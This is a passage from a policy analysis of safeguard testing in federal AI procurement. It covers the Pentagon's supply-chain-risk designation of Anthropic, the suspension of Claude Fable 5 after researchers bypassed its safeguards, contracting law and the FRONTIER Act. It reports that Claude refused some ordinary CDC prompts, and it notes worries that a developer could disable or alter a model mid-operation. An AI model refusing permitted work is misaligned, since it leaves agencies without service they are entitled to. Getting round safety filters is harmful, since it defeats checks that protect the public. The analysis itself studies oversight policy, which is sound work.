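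Having a second supplier ready would help more. The claims agency could pay another tested developer $2.5 million over the life of the contract to stand by, which is less than the $4 million of work that Alder's two-month repair holds up. This works only if the standby model can replace Alder's without much rebuilding and doesn't have the same flaw. Many models share weaknesses, so a strict pass mark could leave the agency with no supplier.

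### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed its agreement with the company in July 2025. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a contract term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in mass surveillance.

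On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that if it did not, he would declare it a supply chain risk, which would treat the company as a danger to national security. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which would treat the company as essential to national security, to force it to provide Claude without restrictions.

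Anthropic refused, and on the afternoon of the deadline Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later. The written justification came afterwards, in a four-page memo of 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Hegseth then signed designations under two statutes. Anthropic (2026) told an appeals court that one determination, dated 3 March, did not reach the company until 19 March.

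Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the first on 26 March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. Unrebutted evidence showed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government stopped arguing that it could. Lin found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misapplied a statute about covert sabotage to an open disagreement over contract terms. The record also contained no discussion of less drastic measures, though the statute required Hegseth to consider them.

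Under an existing process, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test a new Claude model with prompts that resemble the planned work before the Pentagon deploys it. Those tests were the obvious place to find evidence that Claude was unsafe, but the government produced no failed test and did not explain in its record why the tests would miss a hidden defect.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The statute covers the risk that someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court did not require malice. It was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could influence it through updates. The court excused the lack of advance process because the situation was urgent, with war with Iran beginning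 within days of the dispute. It also attributed the designation to the failed negotiations, not to Anthropic's speech.

ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over how to read the statute. The ruling covers work for the Pentagon but does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the government.

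Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical technology keeps control over lawful military uses. This is a serious argument, because a commander needs to know whether a model will refuse an order. But the Pentagon could have dealt with that by buying from another supplier, which Lin's decision left it free to do. The dispute was over the much broader exclusion.

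On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until then, contractors must treat the order as binding, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

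The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could make it risky for a developer to meet a testing condition on safeguards. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the court counted past refusals by Claude against Anthropic, even though the company had resolved them. In one dispute described in the California case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts because of safeguards meant for other users. If an agency added a pass mark for safeguards, Alder could fail for refusing too little and then face exclusion as a supply chain risk for refusing too much. A testing clause would have to state which refusals the government wants and protect a developer whose model makes them.

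### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The suspension of Fable 5 was closer to a failed test, because it began with a technical finding. Sexton notes that the administration officials who learned of the Amazon researchers' bypass had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. The export controls of 12 June then forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide, although the government had not systematically compared Fable 5 with its rivals. Sexton argues that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but was treated very differently, and he asks, without offering direct evidence, whether Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon influenced the decision.

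The suspension ended within 19 days, after Anthropic trained its new filter and promised early access to certain future models. Commerce never explained its decision, so nobody outside the negotiations knows whether a filter that blocked 95% of attempts, instead of more than 99%, would have been enough, or whether the promise of access mattered more than the filter.

The case supports a pass mark in one respect, because the government acted on a finding at great cost to Anthropic, and Anthropic produced a fix. But the government applied that pressure through export law, which affected every customer. A federal contract would not have allowed it to take the model off the commercial market. The government also hadn't set a standard before the finding, so there was no agreed point at which Anthropic could say it had passed.

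One exclusion followed a dispute over contract terms and the other followed an outside company's report, so neither resulted from a test under a contract. They are therefore better evidence of what officials do with wide discretion than of what they would do under a clear clause. Contracting officers regularly reject bids that arrive a few minutes late, even attractive ones, because everyone knows the rule and officials have little room to bend it. A numerical pass mark published before bids came in could work similarly, though the strength of a safeguard is much harder to measure than whether a bid is late.

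### The president's power to set contract terms

The Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949 lets the president set purchasing policy to give the government an "economical and efficient" system. If Trump ordered every agency to adopt a pass mark, he would probably rely on this Act, and courts would ask whether the order served that purpose.

The most helpful precedent is *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979). President Jimmy Carter had set voluntary limits on wage and price increases, then required companies with federal contracts worth more than $5 million to follow them. The D.C. Circuit upheld the requirement. It looked for a "sufficiently close nexus", or connection, between the order and the goals of economy and efficiency, and found one because restraint by contractors would probably hold down what the government paid.

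Unions objected that Carter had made the limits mandatory, which Congress had forbidden. The court answered that nobody has a right to a government contract. The same reasoning would help defend a testing condition against a challenge based on the disclaimer in Executive Order 14409, since a developer that disliked the test could give up federal work. But the court warned that it was not giving the president a "blank check".

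Later courts took that warning seriously. In 2021 President Biden used the same Act to require federal contractors to have their employees vaccinated against COVID-19. The government argued that healthier workers would miss less work, making contractors more efficient. Federal appeals courts for the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits ruled against the mandate early in the litigation, broadly because they thought it regulated public health rather than purchasing. The Ninth Circuit upheld it, but vacated its decision after Biden ended the mandate. The Supreme Court never settled the disagreement.

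A pass mark for the version that federal staff will use is easy to defend under these cases, because a model that leaks benefit records or takes unrequested actions is a worse product for the government. Making an award depend on whether the public could use the model to make a weapon is harder to defend. The government could argue that attacks by other users would cost it money too, but that is close to the reasoning that three circuits rejected for vaccine requirements. A requirement like Americans for Responsible Innovation's greenlight, which depends on approval for public release, would be most at risk. An access-only condition would be harder to defend than a pass mark for the federal version but easier than the other two, since information about a model's dangers helps the government protect itself even when the danger comes from other people.

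An agency could avoid the argument about presidential power by writing its own clause, but the law on competition for federal contracts allows restrictive conditions only as far as the agency's needs or another law justify them. An agency buying a claims summariser could easily justify a test for leaks of private records. It would struggle to justify requiring the summariser to pass a test of chemical weapons knowledge, unless Congress had mandated such a test.

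### How a developer could challenge a fail

Alder's legal options would depend on when the test affected it.

| What the government does | Alder's main argument | What would help the government |
|---|---|---|
| Requires a pass in the solicitation | The requirement goes beyond the agency's needs | A clear link between the test and the planned use |
| Rejects Alder's bid after a fail | The testers were unreasonable or departed from the stated criteria | A published standard and records of every run |
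| Stops using Alder's model during the contract | The agency broke the terms of the contract | A clause that sets out the trigger and the retest |
| Refuses Alder at one agency after another because of the same fail | The government has debarred Alder without the required procedure | Separate decisions, notice and a chance to respond |

The challenges in the first two rows are bid protests, and the third is an ordinary contract dispute. A bidder can file a protest with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), a congressional watchdog, or with the Court of Federal Claims. The bidder must object to the terms of a solicitation before bids are due, so Alder could not wait for its test result before challenging the pass mark.

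The GAO and the court would ask whether the evaluation was reasonable and followed the solicitation. They would not normally rerun the test or substitute their judgement for the testers'. This favours an agency that published its standard and kept good records. An agency that relied on a classified benchmark would have much less evidence to present, although the court can review protected material.

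The GAO also has 100 days to decide a protest, and a timely one usually stops the contract from going ahead until then. That would hold up about $6.6 million of work on Alder's contract. The agency can override the stop for urgent reasons, but a claims office would find that difficult. Some officials might therefore prefer to waive a fail quietly, especially if the failed bidder had good lawyers.

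The fourth row concerns the rule against "de facto debarment". Formal debarment requires notice and a chance to respond, and it normally lasts no more than three years. It is meant to protect the government from irresponsible contractors. A failing result would rarely justify it, because the result concerns a model and not the company's honesty.

The Constitution may also protect Alder. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit considered the case of Hesai, which the Pentagon had publicly labelled a "Chinese military company". As Judge Lin explains in her order, the label damaged Hesai's reputation and made it automatically ineligible for some contracts. The government had to notify Hesai first, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply, unless there was an urgent reason not to. A published government-wide list of failed models could have the same two effects. Alder would then have a strong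 case for seeing the results before the list appeared. A single agency that merely chose a rival's model would owe Alder much less.

The government could avoid some of these challenges by using supply chain law. The statute in the California case appears to rule out review in a bid protest when the government limits disclosure of its reasons. Lawfare argues that this bar on review may be narrower than it looks and that Anthropic had other ways to get into court. Lin read that statute as covering only covert sabotage, but the D.C. Circuit read the statute in its own case much more broadly. An official with a contested or classified test result might therefore be tempted to call the model a supply chain risk. That possibility weakens the case for having a pass mark at all, because the government has less reason to bind itself to a test if it can exclude Alder without one.

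### Recusal rules and outside assessors

In its letter to Trump, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed recusal rules for reviewers whose government entity is in active litigation, a contract dispute or an enforcement action with the developer. The rules would have disqualified Michael from assessing Anthropic while he was negotiating with it. The Pentagon's regulations already assigned the risk assessment under the California statute to a different official, the under secretary for intelligence, but the Pentagon did not follow them.

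The difficulty is deciding what counts as a "government entity". Anthropic's lawsuit named the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, and the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI. If the rule applied to whole departments, a developer could disqualify both of the government's main testing bodies by suing their parent departments. The rule would work better if it applied only to the people and offices involved in the dispute. Even then, recusing a reviewer would not remove pressure from a secretary or president who has already announced the outcome. Former officials' account of White House influence over CAISI suggests that pressure can also come from above.

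The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that, under Executive Order 14409, the NSA director both helps set the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. It suggests bringing in federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to check the agencies' work. These centers have secure facilities and experience with the agencies involved, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision.

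An assessor who understood how the Pentagon received and ran Claude could have helped with the central technical claim in Michael's memo by telling Hegseth that Anthropic had no means of switching Claude off. But the centers depend on government sponsors, in several cases the Pentagon itself, so they are more clearly independent of developers than of the department that would exclude one. The agency could also ignore their advice. An assessor would therefore be most useful if the contract required the agency to give Alder the unclassified part of the assessment and explain any departure from it, including waiving a fail.

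### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. Under the act, government-licensed private companies called independent verification organizations would review frontier developers. Sexton explains that a verifier would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce. The secretary could then issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the model, even during development. These powers would apply whether or not the developer sold anything to the government.

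Such an order would have far more force than a lost contract and, unlike the Fable 5 suspension, would rest on a written finding from a licensed body. But the developer would pay the verifier, and a political appointee would decide whether to act on its report. Sexton also points out that nobody would have to decide before release whether a model should go ahead. The bill therefore covers emergencies without setting a regular pass mark, so an agency would still need its own rule for a model that was too risky to buy but posed no imminent catastrophe.

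The bill has moved slowly. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a committee vote in September and for new language on keeping models contained (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). On 17 September, the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said the wider package of AI bills could be ready for a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

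Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* suggests that the government examine developers itself at first and bring in private verifiers only once enough of them are competent. It also suggests a firmer check on emergency powers. An emergency order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under that rule, the Fable 5 order of 12 June would have expired on 15 June unless the Commerce Department had defended it in court.
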